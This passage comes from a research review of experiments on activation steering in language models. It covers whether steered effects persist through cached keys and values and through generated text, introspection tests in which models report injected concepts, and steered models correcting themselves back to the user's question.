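Recomputing a cache can matter a great deal in other settings. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model based on Qwen3 8B writes a summary of each block of its reasoning and afterwards attends only to the summary. When the researchers kept the words of the summaries but recomputed their keys and values without the original blocks, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the original keys and values held useful information beyond the words themselves. The experiment didn't use a steering vector, and the model had been trained to work this way, which may have taught it to store information in the summaries' keys and values.

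Two other studies gave steered text to an unsteered model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors in which 99.7% of the 4,096 entries were zero, leaving about 12 nonzero. When the unsteered model processed this text, its activations pointed slightly towards the vector used to generate the text. Comparing the activations with two candidate vectors identified the right one for 84.6% of texts, against 50% by chance, and for 77.8% after another program had paraphrased them.

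Text can therefore restore part of a steering direction without the cache, even when the direction has no obvious meaning. However, Ardoin and colleagues measured a trace in the activations and did not measure whether the unsteered model would keep writing in the same way.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model sometimes abandons the steered subject once steering stops. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards subjects unrelated to the user's question and collected answers in which it had corrected itself. They then gave the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each answer to the unsteered model and let it continue. The unsteered model broke off and started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half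 of those made under steering.

Off-topic text can prompt a model to return to the question, which would shorten the effect instead of prolonging it. This seems most likely when the steered opening is a plain mistake. An opening in formal language, for example, gives the model nothing to correct. The researchers counted only explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right", so their figures don't show how many of the other answers stayed off topic and how many returned to the question without such a remark.

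### Keeping the cache and fixing the text

The opposite condition has a steered cache and text that the researchers chose. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often said the word was intentional.

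The conversation contained the same words in both cases, so the difference had to come from the altered states. Adding a vector for a different word controlled for the disturbance itself. Adding the "bread" vector only at the later question didn't have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply. The effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle of the model, but steering at about two-thirds of its depth didn't work.

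Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this across turns, in the experiment where a Qwen model became much more likely to report an injected concept after reading about how that could work. They also asked the model to choose the concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, it picked the right concept 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but it never identified cats or bread. They read these choices from layer 62 of 64 because the signal faded in the last few layers.

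Similarly, the signal for "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped sharply before the output. Researchers who look only at the answers could therefore conclude too early that the effect has gone.

The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked the model whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", steering raised the probability of "yes" by 36 points, even without the explanatory document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Steering also shifted answers by up to 26 points on some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance when the model is unsure, although random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

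Neither study shows how long a cached effect lasts, because both times the question came soon after the steered text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also steered the whole first turn, which made up most of the context. Adding hundreds of neutral tokens before the question would test the dilution argument directly. Another test would be to ask the model about something unrelated and count how often the steered concept comes up, since a model that can pick "programming" from a list may not keep writing about it.

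*SCIT* (2026) swapped cached states between pairs of problems in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, so no written reasoning could carry the answer. In models about the size of GPT-2, swapping values in the middle-to-late layers transferred the other problem's answer, while swapping keys or only the current activation had little effect. The pattern was less reliable in an 8-billion-parameter model.

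### What happens if steering continues?

In an earlier test on 120 questions, Vitenko added the vector at every paragraph break and found that its effect neither grew nor shrank during an answer. Without steering, 16% of the first five paragraphs began with a sign of doubt, and the share rose to 47% for paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, it was at most 0.5% at every stage. Paragraph length stayed about the same and repetition fell, so the vectors didn't seem to build up and damage the text. Vitenko suggests that this may be because paragraph breaks are only 3% to 5% of the tokens.

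The traces that Ardoin and colleagues detected did grow. They steered every generated token, then trained a classifier to tell from a single token's activation which vector had produced the text. The classifier did little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones. The similarity between the activations and the steering vector also rose. The model reading the text was unsteered, so the growth must come from the text, and later tokens have more of it to attend to. The steered behaviour need not get stronger for this to happen, because even a faint, constant preference for certain words becomes easier to detect as the sample gets larger.

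In McKenzie and colleagues' main experiment, the effect sometimes shrank even though they steered every generated token. The model answered 38 questions that asked for an explanation, and they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards body positions while explaining how to calculate a probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though this still included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

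Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of the model's answers, and in fewer than 1% of answers from four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

The researchers then asked whether the corrected text alone could keep the answer on topic. They used a simple relevance score and 447 answers in which the model had corrected itself:

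| Text scored, all under steering | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage more than tripled the score while the vector was still on, so text can counteract a vector as well as prolong its effect. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement after a correction. They suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, or that the act of correcting may activate something else in the model.

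Selection could also explain some of the remaining half. Under the paper's definition, an answer is a recovery only if its last attempt scores higher than its first. If the researchers chose the 447 answers that way, the model's own text had already been selected for a higher score, while the continuations of the on-topic passage had not. A fairer comparison would keep the correction, delete the text after it, and let the steered model continue from there several times.
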